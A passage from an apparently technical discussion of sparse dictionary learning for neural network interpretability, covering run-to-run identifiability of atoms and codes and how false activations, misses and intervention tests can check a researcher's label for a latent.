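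Without a true dictionary, E = D − D* is undefined, and the angle between the dictionaries from two runs measures only how much the result depends on the seed. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability as agreement between runs in both the atoms and the codes.

Support errors can still be defined relative to a claim about what a latent represents. If a researcher labels a latent "text about Paris", then firing on a text about London is a false activation, and failing to fire on a text about Paris is a miss. Both are errors whether or not the network has a single direction for Paris. The label may also imply that changing the latent changes the model's output about Paris and little else, which an intervention can test. Such tests can refute a label without determining whether another set of atoms would describe the same activations equally well.
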